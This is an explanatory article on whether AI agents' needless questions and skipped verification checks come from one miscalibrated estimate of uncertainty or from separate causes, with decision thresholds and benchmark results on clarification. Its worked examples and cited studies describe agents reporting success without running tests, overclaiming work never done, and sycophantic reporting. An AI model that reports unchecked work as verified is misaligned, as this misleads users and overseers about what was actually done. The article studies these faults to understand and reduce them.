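# Do over-asking and under-checking in AI agents have one cause or two?

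## What are over-asking and under-checking?

Over-asking and under-checking are two faults in how AI agents carry out work for people. An agent over-asks when it asks the user a question that isn't worth the interruption. It under-checks when it finishes a task, or reports it finished, without making a worthwhile check. A needless question looks like too little confidence and a skipped check looks like too much, but both could come from a poor sense of uncertainty or a tendency to please the user. Training may instead have produced each fault separately. A model can have one fault without the other, and failing to ask is also common, so neither fault describes agents in general.

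Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own process and use of tools, instead of following a fixed script as older software would. While a chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one, an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs something from a person. An agent has four parts: the model; the harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails around the model; the tools, such as a code editor or an email account; and the environment, which determines which files and systems the agent can reach.

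Suppose a developer asks an agent to split the full-name column in a customer database into two columns, for first and last name, and to keep the old column for now. The agent opens the table, reads the code that uses it and writes a script to make the change. Then it stops to ask whether it should keep or delete the old column, which the developer had already told it to keep. The developer repeats the answer, and the agent runs the script and reports, "The change is complete and everything works." But it never ran the project's automated tests, which are small programs that check for broken code and would have taken two minutes to run.

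### Costs and benefits

Over-asking means asking the user a question, or for confirmation, when the expected benefit of the answer doesn't justify the interruption. An answer is useful only if it might change what the agent does next, and at the first stop it could not. The interruption took the developer's attention and left the agent idle. The agent asked only one question there, so counting questions would not reveal the problem.

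The same table also has some customers with a single name and others with a three-part surname, and the request gives no rule for splitting these names. Asking how to split them could prevent errors in a few thousand records. An agent could ask five questions like this without over-asking. But if a style guide in the project's files already has the rule, the agent should look there first. Anthropic makes this distinction between gaps an agent can fill by finding information and questions of preference or intent that only the user can answer.

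Under-checking is finishing or reporting a task without a check whose expected benefit outweighs the time and effort it takes. Two minutes of testing is a small effort compared with the harm of a billing page that fails for every customer. If the agent had only corrected a spelling mistake in a comment, which doesn't affect how the program runs, skipping the tests would have been sensible. Both definitions use expected values, so what matters is what the agent could have known at the time. A test can be worth running even if it finds nothing, so skipping it is still under-checking when the code turns out to work.

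Developers try to limit both over-asking and under-checking. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour, Askell and Carlsmith count it as a fault when Claude checks in or asks questions "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks", but they also want it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar compromise, in which an agent fills in missing details itself but carefully controls side effects.

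### Who is asking, and for what

Some interruptions come from the software around the model. A permission prompt, such as a box requesting approval to run a script, is one of these. Anthropic's developer guide distinguishes permission prompts, which the software raises when no rule has already approved an action, from questions that Claude chooses to ask the user by calling a dedicated tool. The question about the old column came from the model, and only questions of that kind can show that a model over-asks.

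Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. This figure reflects the software's settings, so it doesn't show that the model asks for a great deal it does not need. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, an alternative to approving actions by hand, the default on several plans. That changed how often users see these prompts without requiring a change to the model.

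An agent may ask for clarification when it lacks information, such as where to split a three-part surname, or for confirmation of something it already plans to do, as in "Shall I run this on the live database?" Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on half a million completed turns in Claude Code and classified why Claude stopped. Clarifying vague or incomplete requests accounted for 13%, and getting approval or confirmation for 11%. Anthropic concedes that some of Claude's questions may be unnecessary.

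Clarifying questions address request uncertainty, which is doubt about what the user wants. Work uncertainty is doubt about whether the agent's action or result is correct, and the user often cannot resolve it. The developer knows no better than the agent whether the new script runs cleanly, but both could find out by running the tests. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a document on how its models should behave, makes much the same division. It recommends clarifying questions to address the risk of misunderstanding a task, and measures such as expressing uncertainty to address mistakes in carrying it out. A single measure of how unsure the agent is would not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that an ambiguous request calls for clarification while a missing fact calls for looking it up or deferring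 to someone else, and that an agent cannot tell which to do from one combined score.

An agent may ask for confirmation without having either kind of doubt. It may be sure of the request and of its script, and ask because the action is hard to undo or because the user wanted a say. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), nine models did web tasks for simulated users, and 53% of the agents' questions concerned a requirement the user had already stated. These resemble the old-column question, but a question about something already stated can still be worth asking. When users asked to review an action before the agent took it, the agents asked mostly to confirm, which is what those users wanted.

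### True, verified and honest

The final message, "everything works", is a different problem called an unverified completion claim. This is a report of success that no check made during the run supports, whether or not the work is correct. If the developer runs the tests the next morning, they may show that the claim was true or false, but it was unverified when the agent made it. A claim can also be verified and still be false. For example, the agent might run every test and see them all pass, but no test covers customers with a single name, and their invoices go out blank.

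*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines an overclaim as a final response that reports work the agent did not do, according to the transcript of its actions. This criterion does not depend on the agent's intent or the quality of its work. If an agent writes "I ran the tests and they all passed" without having run them, that is an overclaim even if the tests would have passed. If it writes only "Everything works" without checking, the claim is unverified but is not an overclaim, because it does not report a specific action.

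Under-checking can also occur with an honest report. In their file-review tasks, Smyth and colleagues use a separate label, "admission", for agents that left files unread and said so. Similarly, an agent that wrote "I have not run the tests" would mislead nobody, but it would still have skipped two minutes of worthwhile work. By contrast, in the spelling correction, a plain "fixed" is unverified, but no sensible check is missing. Studies that count reports therefore measure something different from studies that count checks, even if unverified claims and missing checks often occur together.

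### Calibration and discrimination

Such an agent may not know how sure to be, which could mean that it has poor calibration or poor discrimination. Suppose an agent states, for each finished job, the probability that the work is correct. Its calibration is how closely these probabilities match observed frequencies. If it is well calibrated, claims it makes at 80% come true 80% of the time. Its discrimination is how well it gives higher confidence to the jobs that succeed than to the jobs that fail. The table shows the confidence that three invented agents state for each of ten database changes, half of which are correct.

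| Change | Outcome | Flat agent | Inflated agent | Informative agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 50% | 95% | 80% |
| 2 | Correct | 50% | 95% | 80% |
| 3 | Correct | 50% | 95% | 80% |
| 4 | Correct | 50% | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | Correct | 50% | 95% | 20% |
| 6 | Wrong | 50% | 85% | 80% |
| 7 | Wrong | 50% | 85% | 20% |
| 8 | Wrong | 50% | 85% | 20% |
| 9 | Wrong | 50% | 85% | 20% |
| 10 | Wrong | 50% | 85% | 20% |
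| **Expected calibration error** | | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Expected calibration error measures how far confidence differs from accuracy. Predictions are grouped by confidence, and the error is the average gap between each group's mean confidence and the share of its predictions that were correct, weighted by group size. Zero is perfect. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

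The flat agent is right half the time and reports 50% confidence for every change, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions are useless for deciding which changes to test. If it runs the tests whenever its confidence is below 60%, it tests all ten changes; if the threshold is 40%, it tests none. With a threshold of 60%, the informative agent tests five changes and catches four of the five bad ones. The inflated agent tests nothing at 60%, but a threshold of 90% would pick out exactly the five failures. Its confidence levels are far too high but rank the changes perfectly, so rescaling them would solve the problem. Rescaling can't help the flat agent, because it gives every change the same confidence.

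Something close to the flat agent exists. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), coding agents attempted 100 software tasks, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability that each solution was correct. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates averaged 73%, but the true success rate was 35%. A standard statistical adjustment, fitted to the outcomes afterwards, cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC, which measures how well the estimates rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, was only 0.58, with a margin of error that included 0.5, the level of chance. The adjustment couldn't raise it because it didn't change the order of the estimates. The adjusted estimates were accurate on average but still gave little help in finding the incorrect solutions.

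### Three explanations

An agent's habits come partly from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making rewarded behaviour more frequent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. People can reward only what they notice, so they may prefer a confident report whether or not the agent checked its work. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judge with a program that checks the outcome, such as whether code passes its tests. The reward then depends on what the program measures, which may not include the accuracy of the agent's final message.

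Sycophancy means telling or giving users what they seem to want at the expense of accuracy. A familiar example is a model that abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees with it. Smyth and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for echoing a view that the user has expressed, and the overclaims they describe are not sycophancy in that sense. In the wider sense, a baseless claim that "everything works" may well be sycophantic, since it is what the developer hoped to hear.

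The shared-uncertainty explanation is that both faults come from one failure to estimate or represent uncertainty. On this view, the database agent has too much doubt about a column the request had settled and too little about a script that nobody had tested.

According to the separate-pressures explanation, over-asking and under-checking have separate causes in training. Anthropic describes placing Claude in ambiguous training scenarios and reinforcing the choice to pause rather than assume. An agent trained this way could learn to pause even when a request is clear. That training wouldn't teach it to skip tests, so under-checking would need another cause, perhaps a reward for work that merely looks finished.

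According to the shared-approval explanation, over-asking and under-checking both come from a learned tendency to please the user. The agent asks needless questions to show deference, and it reports success without checking because the user will welcome good news.

Training plays some part in all three explanations. Lin and colleagues report evidence that RLHF-style tuning can make a model's stated confidence less reliable and more overconfident, which would make training a cause of bad uncertainty estimates too. Evidence that a training run changed how a model asks or reports therefore doesn't by itself support separate pressures. The explanations differ on whether training acted through a single estimate of doubt, through a general tendency to please, or on two largely unrelated habits. A real model could also combine these.

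Whether the two faults share a cause affects how developers should fix them. If both come from poor uncertainty estimates, a developer who improves the estimates should see needless questions and skipped checks decline together. If the causes are separate, an agent with excellent estimates could still ask about the old column, and each fault would need its own remedy. A crude remedy could also do harm, since penalising all questions would remove the useful one about three-part surnames along with the needless one about the old column. If the cause is a tendency to please, better estimates might change little, because an agent can correctly expect its script to fail and still report that everything works.

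## Can one wrong estimate of uncertainty cause both?

One bad estimate of uncertainty can cause both over-asking and under-checking, but uniform overconfidence or underconfidence can't. An agent that is always too confident skips useful questions as well as useful checks, and one that is always too doubtful asks and checks more than it should. An agent that asks needlessly and also skips useful checks must be too doubtful in some situations and too confident in others, or it must misjudge the downsides of asking and checking.

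### The decision rule

Let p be the agent's estimate of the chance that it will succeed if it simply goes ahead, and let L be the loss if it fails. Going ahead has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. If a question or check costs c and would remove that loss entirely, it is worth making when

(1 − p) × L > c

Rearranging this gives p < 1 − c/L, so the agent should ask or check when its confidence is below the threshold 1 − c/L. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost when the estimates are correct. Their proof is about a model that either acts on its own decision or passes it to a person, but the arithmetic is the same for a check.

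Suppose an error loses 100 points, a question 20 and a check 5. The agent should then ask when p, the probability that it is right, is below 0.80 and check when p is below 0.95. At 0.90, for example, the expected loss from an error is 10 points, which justifies a check but not a question.

This rule is a special case of a more general one. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compare the expected result of the agent's best action now with that of its best action after each possible answer. A question is worth asking if the improvement outweighs the burden on the user. The developer's answer about the old column therefore had no value, however unsure the agent was. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove the equivalent for checks, that information does not lower the expected loss of an action the agent will take regardless.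 For example, running tests does not help an agent that would deliver its script even if they failed.

### Imperfect checks and fallible people

Checks rarely remove the whole loss, because an agent can miss an error, or find one and fail to fix it. If a check removes a share r of errors, the rule becomes (1 − p) × r × L > c. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured both detection and repair for ten agents working on command-line tasks. On average, the agents detected 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those they detected, so checking removed roughly 30% of errors. With r = 0.30 and c = 5, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.83, and skipping the check at 0.90 is no longer a fault. Checking can also do harm, because a false alarm may lead an agent to waste time or break something that worked. About 10% of correct solutions failed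 the agents' own checks, so c should include the expected harm from false alarms.

An agent may also have to choose between a quick check and a thorough one. According to *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), the thorough check is worthwhile if its added cost is no more than the loss from an error multiplied by the probability of an error and the added chance of removing it. If a full set of tests costs 4 more than a quick look and removes another 20% of errors, the agent should run it only when p is 0.80 or less. This rule covers only errors already in the work, not ones the agent makes after the check.

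Checking also stops being useful when confidence is very low. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system with calibrated estimates does best with two confidence thresholds. It should accept work above the upper threshold, reject work below the lower one, and run a thorough check only in between. An agent that is almost certain its script is broken should fix it before running the tests.

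High stakes can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues show that as the harm from an error grows, the best choice can change from going ahead to checking first, and then to declining without checking. Suppose an agent is about to post a parcel to an address that has a 40% chance of being out of date. If a check that is right 90% of the time confirms the address, there is still about a 7% chance that it is out of date. If declining does 20 units of harm and losing the parcel does more than about 290, the agent should decline whatever the check finds, so it has no reason to check.

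The person who answers a question may be wrong too. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, gives a formula for this under the name Bayesian self-escalation. A small model works on a task, updates its estimate of success as it goes, and can hand the task to a stronger model. Let b be the small model's current estimate, q the stronger model's chance of success, and γ the cost of handing over. The small model has T − t steps left, and each costs κ. It should hand over when

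γ + (1 − q) × L < (T − t) × κ + (1 − b) × L

The left side is the cost of handing over plus the expected loss if the stronger model fails. The right side is the cost of finishing alone plus the expected loss if the small model fails. No steps remain at the end of the run, so the condition reduces to b < q − γ/L. If the helper is always right, q is 1 and this is the original rule. The formula also applies to asking a user a question if q is the chance that the agent succeeds by following the answer. If a question costs 20 and q = 0.90, the threshold for asking falls from 0.80 to 0.70.

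*CAPTURE* (2026), which concerns agents that learn users' preferences, derives the same condition with the loss set to 1: ask when the agent's chance of error exceeds the penalty for asking plus the answer's error rate. It adds that an agent can do better by combining the answer with its own evidence than by simply obeying the answer. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) also accounts for uninformative answers. It assumes that a person is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% and wrong 5%. With these figures, the asking threshold in the example is about 0.71 if the agent uses its own judgement after an uninformative answer.

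Shaikh's formula has two weaknesses. It treats q as constant, but the tasks on which an agent needs help are often hard for the helper too. In Shaikh's test on 257 programming tasks, the stronger model solved 81% overall but only 56% of those the small model had failed. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence before deciding. In a simulation, a model that followed the formula handed over 68% of tasks, many of them at the first step, while the best policy handed over 40% and was more accurate. An agent with correct estimates can therefore still ask too often, because it doesn't account for the evidence it would get by waiting.

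An answer can arrive too late to be useful. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a key detail from agents' instructions and supplied it at set points in the run. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents that never learned a missing detail about the goal had a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, against 80% with full instructions. Supplying the detail a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but supplying it at three tenths raised it to only 50%, and at seven tenths there was no gain. The answer recovered about 95% of the possible improvement at a tenth of the run and 25% at three tenths. If the same shares applied in the example, a question at p = 0.60 would be worth 38 at the earlier point and 10 at the later one. Since the question costs 20, it would be worthwhile at the earlier point but over-asking at the later one.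 The groups of tasks were small. Details about input data kept their value until about halfway through the run.

### Four agents with the same tasks

Comparing several agents that apply the simple rule to the same tasks shows which errors produce which faults. Before acting, an agent decides whether to ask if it has understood the request. Afterwards, it decides whether to check its work. Misunderstanding the request carries a penalty of 100, as does getting the work wrong. The agent's chance of being right is 0.97 for each on safe tasks and 0.60 for each on risky tasks. It uses one estimate of that chance for both decisions.

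With correct estimates, the agent should neither ask nor check on safe tasks, where the expected loss from each decision is 3, and should do both on risky tasks, where it is 40. The table compares this agent with four faulty ones. The last column is the average cost per task, including losses, for an even mix of safe and risky tasks.

| Agent | Estimate on safe tasks | Estimate on risky tasks | Faults on safe tasks | Faults on risky tasks | Average cost |
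|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.97 | 0.60 | None | None | 15.5 |
| Overconfident: estimates 0.4 too high, up to a maximum of 1 | 1 | 1 | None | Missing question and missing check | 43 |
| Underconfident: estimates 0.2 too low | 0.77 | 0.40 | Needless question and needless check | None | 25 |
| Erratic: one of two estimates at random | 0.70 or 0.99 | 0.70 or 0.99 | Needless question and needless check on half | Missing question and missing check on half | 34 |
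| Wrong costs: treats a question as costing 1 and a check as costing 50 | 0.97 | 0.60 | Needless question | Missing check | 41.5 |

Only the erratic agent and the agent with wrong costs over-ask and also under-check. The agent with wrong costs has perfect estimates, but it asks whenever p is below 0.99 and checks only when p is below 0.50.

### Why a constant bias can't cause both

An agent asks a needless question only when it underestimates its chance of success, putting it below the threshold when the true chance is above it. It skips a needed check only when it overestimates that chance. Estimates that are always wrong in the same direction can therefore cause one of these faults but never both. This holds even if the size of the error varies, and for any thresholds that correctly weigh the harm of mistakes against the burden of asking or checking.

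DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias has the same effect as moving the threshold by that amount in the opposite direction. Overconfidence of 0.4 lowers the asking threshold from 0.80 to 0.40 and the checking threshold from 0.95 to 0.55, so a risky task at 0.60 clears both. Underconfidence of 0.2 raises them to 1.00 and 1.15, which no task can clear. The size of the bias affects how much goes wrong. If users' answers were right only 90% of the time, the underconfident agent's estimate of 0.77 would clear the lower asking threshold of 0.70, and it would stop asking needless questions. But underconfidence of any size would not make it skip a worthwhile check.

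In Shaikh's simulation, overconfidence made the small model ask for less help when it needed more. Shaikh made some failing attempts look like successes, so that the model was confident but wrong. As the share of failures disguised in this way rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, and the share of tasks the model handed over fell from 47% to 37%.

Under the same rule, when asking a question is a greater burden than running a check, any confidence low enough to justify asking also justifies checking. An agent following the rule that asks and then skips the check in the same task must have weighed those burdens wrongly or become more confident in between. This applies to the database agent if interrupting the developer was a greater burden than two minutes of testing. A useful answer might have raised its confidence, but the developer only repeated an instruction the agent already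 had.

### Errors that can cause both

The erratic agent makes both faults because its confidence is unrelated to the difficulty of the task, which gives it an AUROC of 0.5. Discrimination this poor is realistic for judging code, since Kaddour and colleagues obtained near-chance estimates with GPT-5.2-Codex. But the erratic agent also makes the opposite faults, checking needlessly on half the safe tasks and failing to ask on half the risky ones. If poor discrimination is the cause, developers should see these mistakes too.

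Recalibration would not fix this agent. Since the agent succeeds 78.5% of the time at either level of confidence, recalibration would replace both of its estimates with 0.785. The agent would then ask and check on every task, which would remove the missing checks but double the needless questions. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) divides the loss from bad decisions into a part due to miscalibration, which recalibration removes, and a part due to giving the same estimate to cases with different odds, which remains.

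Frequent under-checking still requires some miscalibration. If a calibrated agent rates a group of tasks at 0.95 or higher, at least 95% of them succeed. So in the example, at most about one in twenty of those tasks can be risky.

An agent can also be underconfident on one kind of task and overconfident on another. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred several models' confidence from how often they passed decisions to a person. GPT-5-mini's inferred confidence averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But it was up to 38 points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some decisions about toxic comments. An agent like this would ask needlessly about loans and act too readily on comments, while looking well calibrated overall.

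Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were overconfident on a hard task and underconfident on an easier version of it. They asked eleven models to predict people's age at death and to state the chance of being right to within a given number of years. With the narrowest margin, the models' average confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%. With the widest, their confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%. Michael and colleagues attribute this to confidence being a noisy signal that changes too little with difficulty. The idea comes from research on people. Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed that random error around true judgements can make the same data look overconfident or underconfident, depending on the analysis.

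An agent with this pattern is too doubtful on easy tasks and too sure on hard ones, but with the costs in the example, that isn't enough to cause both faults. The agent would have to rate a risky task at 0.95 or more and a safe one below 0.80, which can't happen if its estimates still put tasks in the right order. The pattern does cause both faults if a question costs less than a check, as it might when the user is at hand and the tests take an hour. Suppose the question costs 5 and the check 20, which swaps the thresholds. Estimates of 0.90 for safe tasks and 0.82 for risky ones then lead to a needless question on every safe task and a missing check on every risky one. The pattern was much weaker in the five models trained to reason before answering than in the other six.

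With these swapped costs, an agent could make both faults on one task by using a single estimate for two different uncertainties. Suppose the probability that it has understood the request is 0.97, and the probability that its work is correct is 0.60. If the agent uses 0.85 for both, it asks a needless question and skips a check it should have made.

Otherwise, a single estimate can cause both faults on one task only if it changes during the run. For example, on a task with a true probability of 0.90, the agent should check but not ask. If its estimate is 0.77 at the start and 0.97 at the end, it asks at the start and doesn't check at the end.

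The agent may instead make two separate estimates, doubting the request too much and its own work too little. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) gives one reason why these could go wrong separately. Six models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers that appeared to come from a user. A similar bias could inflate an agent's confidence in its work without affecting how it reads a request, which the user wrote. That would explain the skipped checks, but the needless questions would need another cause. The experiments used short question-answering tasks, so the effect may not carry over to long runs.

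Wrong costs can cause both faults even when the estimates are correct. At a true probability of 0.90, the agent with wrong costs asks needlessly and skips the check on the same task. Ignoring the stakes has a similar effect. Suppose an agent assumes that every error costs 100. At p = 0.75 it asks a question costing 20, even if the error would cost only 10. At p = 0.96 it skips a check costing 5, even if the error would cost 1,000. Dong and colleagues tested mixed stakes in a guessing game where identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing an illness was worth 10. When each question deducted 0.01 points, their method, which weighs the stakes, scored 14.14, while the best fixed confidence threshold scored 11.49.

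An agent has one miscalibration if one correction to one estimate would stop both over-asking and under-checking, and two if each fault needs its own correction.

| Source of error | Can it cause both faults? | On the same task? | One miscalibration or two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | No | No | One |
| Estimates unrelated to difficulty | Yes | No, if a question costs more than a check | One, mainly a failure of discrimination |
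| One estimate used for both doubts | Yes, if a question costs less than a check | Yes, under the same condition | One |
| Bias that changes sign during a run | Yes | Yes | One if a single cause drives the change, otherwise two |
| Separate estimates with opposite errors | Yes | Yes | Two |
| Wrong costs | Yes | Yes | None |

The shared-uncertainty explanation therefore needs a single source of error that runs in both directions. Wrong weights on the downsides of asking and checking fit the other two explanations better. Training could have led the agent, through separate rewards, to give too little weight to the downsides of asking and too much to those of checking. A general tendency to please could do the same if it led the agent to treat a question as a courtesy and a check as an unwelcome delay. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models' thresholds varied widely and largely independently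 of their confidence, so wrong weights are a serious possibility.

### Telling wrong estimates from wrong costs

We often can't tell from one kind of decision whether an agent has the wrong estimate or the wrong cost. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that if success rates never fall as confidence rises, moving the threshold can fully make up for miscalibration. A wrong threshold can also lead to the same decisions as a biased estimate. For example, the overconfident agent skips the same checks as an agent that has perfect estimates but sets the cost of a check at 45 instead of 5.

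A constant bias moves both thresholds by the same amount in the same direction. The agent with wrong costs has an asking threshold that is 0.19 too high and a checking threshold that is 0.45 too low, so no constant bias could explain both its questions and its checks. But two separate biases could. An agent whose confidence was 0.19 too low in the request and 0.45 too high in the work would ask the same questions and skip the same checks. To tell these two agents apart, researchers would need a measure of confidence that doesn't depend on how often the agent asks or checks.

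## How often do agents ask needlessly, and how often do they fail to ask?

Some agents ask needless questions, but researchers have found more models that fail to ask when they should, and one model can do both. Researchers can't detect either fault from the asking rate alone, because they also need to know which tasks called for a question. For example, two agents might each do 100 tasks, half of them unclear, and ask a question on 50. An agent that asks on exactly the unclear tasks makes no mistakes, while one that picks 50 tasks at random asks about 25 needless questions and misses about 25 useful ones.

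### Clear and vague versions of the same task

One way to know whether an agent needs to ask is to write each task in two versions, one with enough detail and one without. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with 500 reports of problems in open-source software. Human reviewers had already judged that each report gave enough detail to solve the problem. A language model then wrote a vaguer version of each, leaving out details such as code snippets and error messages. The agents received one version or the other and could question a simulated user, a language model that had the full report.

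The table shows how often six models asked about a clear report (a needless question) and how often they didn't ask about a vague one (a missed question). The neutral instructions told agents they could ask if anything was unclear, while the strong ones told them asking was critical to success.

| Model | Needless, neutral | Missed, neutral | Needless, strong | Missed, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
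| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |

With neutral instructions, four of the six models failed to ask about most of the vague reports. When the instructions didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked. Llama 3.1 had both faults. It asked questions about 46% of the clear reports and 43% of the vague ones, so whether it asked had almost nothing to do with whether information was missing. When strongly encouraged to ask, it asked about nearly every report.

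Encouragement had a different effect on Claude Sonnet 3.5, which skipped far fewer necessary questions but asked many more needless ones. It behaved as if it needed more confidence to go ahead without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts, which a change in that confidence threshold alone can't explain.

Not asking was sometimes reasonable, because an agent can sometimes work out the missing details from the code. Claude Sonnet 4 often did this, searching widely and trying several solutions. But when the instructions required agents to ask questions, every model solved significantly more of the vague reports, and Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on them reached 89% of its rate on the clear reports.

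Some of these compulsory questions were about which files to change, which an agent can find out for itself. The weaker models still seemed to benefit from asking them. DeepSeek-V2 solved 13% of the reports on which it got this information and 5% of the others, while Qwen 3 Coder solved 52% and 55%. The models chose when to ask, so the reports in each group may have differed in difficulty. Still, it may be worthwhile for a weak agent to ask a question that would waste the user's time if a strong agent asked it.

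### Do newer models ask more?

Newer models differ widely in how often they ask. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from tasks in three existing benchmarks and tested five models from late 2025. Of the four models tested on the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts, Gemini 3 Pro in 12%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The agents' instructions warned that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it, but three of the four still seldom asked.

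GPT-5.2's many questions helped it solve more tasks. Its chance of solving a coding task at least once in three attempts was 69% when it couldn't ask and 91% when it could. On the tasks where the missing detail mattered most, the figure rose from zero to 71%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose only from 45% to 48% on those tasks, so it probably missed useful questions. Comparing only how often the models asked would have suggested that GPT-5.2 was the one with the problem.

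However, GPT-5.2 also asked often when it had less need to. Pu and colleagues ran each altered task several times to see whether the missing detail mattered. They called a task "outcome-critical" if agents always failed without the detail, and "benign" if agents reliably filled it in themselves. On office tasks at a simulated company, GPT-5.2 asked in 74% of attempts at the outcome-critical tasks and 58% of attempts at the benign ones, a small difference for an agent that is supposed to ask only when it matters.

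That doesn't prove that all the questions on benign tasks were needless. There were only 15 of these tasks, and an agent can't know in advance that its guess will be right. The instructions also said that a program would check for exact answers, which made guessing seem risky.

Web search agents still often fail to ask when they should. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 211 search problems, mostly in Chinese, with an average of 2.2 ambiguous points each. A description might fit several people, for example, or a fact might depend on which edition the user meant. When the instructions didn't mention ambiguity, the models averaged between 0.07 and 0.84 questions per problem, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.58. Many runs went wrong because the agent kept searching when only the user could resolve the ambiguity, and this worked less well than guessing.

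All ten models that completed both tests asked more questions when reminded to look out for ambiguity, and their average accuracy rose from 29% to 34%. But Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as often without becoming more accurate.

### Labelling a question as needless

Where no paired version exists, researchers have to judge the questions directly. Pu and colleagues used a language model to do this. It labelled an attempt as "over-clarification" if the agent repeated a question, asked about something the task clearly stated, or asked at least three questions for little improvement. Among attempts with at least one question, it gave this label to 38% of GPT-5.2's, 22% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 15% of Claude Opus 4.5's, 12% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's.

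The first two criteria come close to over-asking as defined here. The third depends on how the attempt turned out, so it can count against a question that was sensible at the time. The judge gave this label to 46% of GPT-5.2's failed attempts. The label also describes whole attempts, so 38% is not the share of GPT-5.2's questions that were needless. The judge also labelled 21% of GPT-5.2's attempts as "under-clarification" because the agent asked too little about what was missing.

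Pu and colleagues also varied how disruptive an interruption seemed. Over 300 attempts at tool-use tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described a user waiting in a live session to answer, and 124 when they described a busy executive who should not be disturbed over minor details. Asking raised average progress through the task by 26 percentage points in the first case and 17 in the second. On average, the 142 questions it dropped had therefore helped about half as much as the ones it kept. The model cut the less useful questions first, but many of those would still have helped.

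### How often agents ask unprompted, and when

Gulati and colleagues gave three models office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions, and ran 100 sessions with each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Pu and colleagues used tasks from the same simulated company but warned the models that information might be missing, and the rates were 87%, 79% and 32%. The selection of tasks differed, but the size of the gap suggests that asking rates depend heavily on instructions.

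GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of these sessions, and Gulati and colleagues call it an "over-clarifier". Its asking rate doesn't support that label, because every task had something missing. Some of the gaps were harmless, so some of the questions may have been needless. But if most of the gaps mattered, GPT-5.2 asked too rarely.

The questions may also have come too late. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through a session, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. By then, a missing detail about the goal had lost most of its value on tool-use tasks, though it kept its value longer on coding tasks. Agents that never learned the detail had a 46% chance of solving a coding task at least once in three attempts. Supplying it a tenth of the way through raised this to 86%, and nine tenths of the way through still raised it to 71%.

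On the office tasks, where the models chose when to ask, the timing of an answer about the goal made no clear difference. Agents rarely succeeded at these tasks even with full instructions, so no answer could have helped much. We therefore can't conclude that the models' questions there were badly timed.

### Questions about what the user has already said

The most recent evidence comes from PersonaCUABench, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026. In 38 of its 74 web tasks, the agent looks up information on live websites, and in the other 36 it takes an action, such as ordering food or sending an email, on a copy of a real site. A language model simulates 44 users, four in each of 11 subject areas: an expert, an older adult, a young adult and someone working to a deadline.

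The agent receives each task in five versions. One is the original instruction, and the other four are rewordings by simulated users, who may leave out requirements or add their own. Nine models attempted all five versions of every task, for a total of 3,330 runs, and could ask up to five questions per run.

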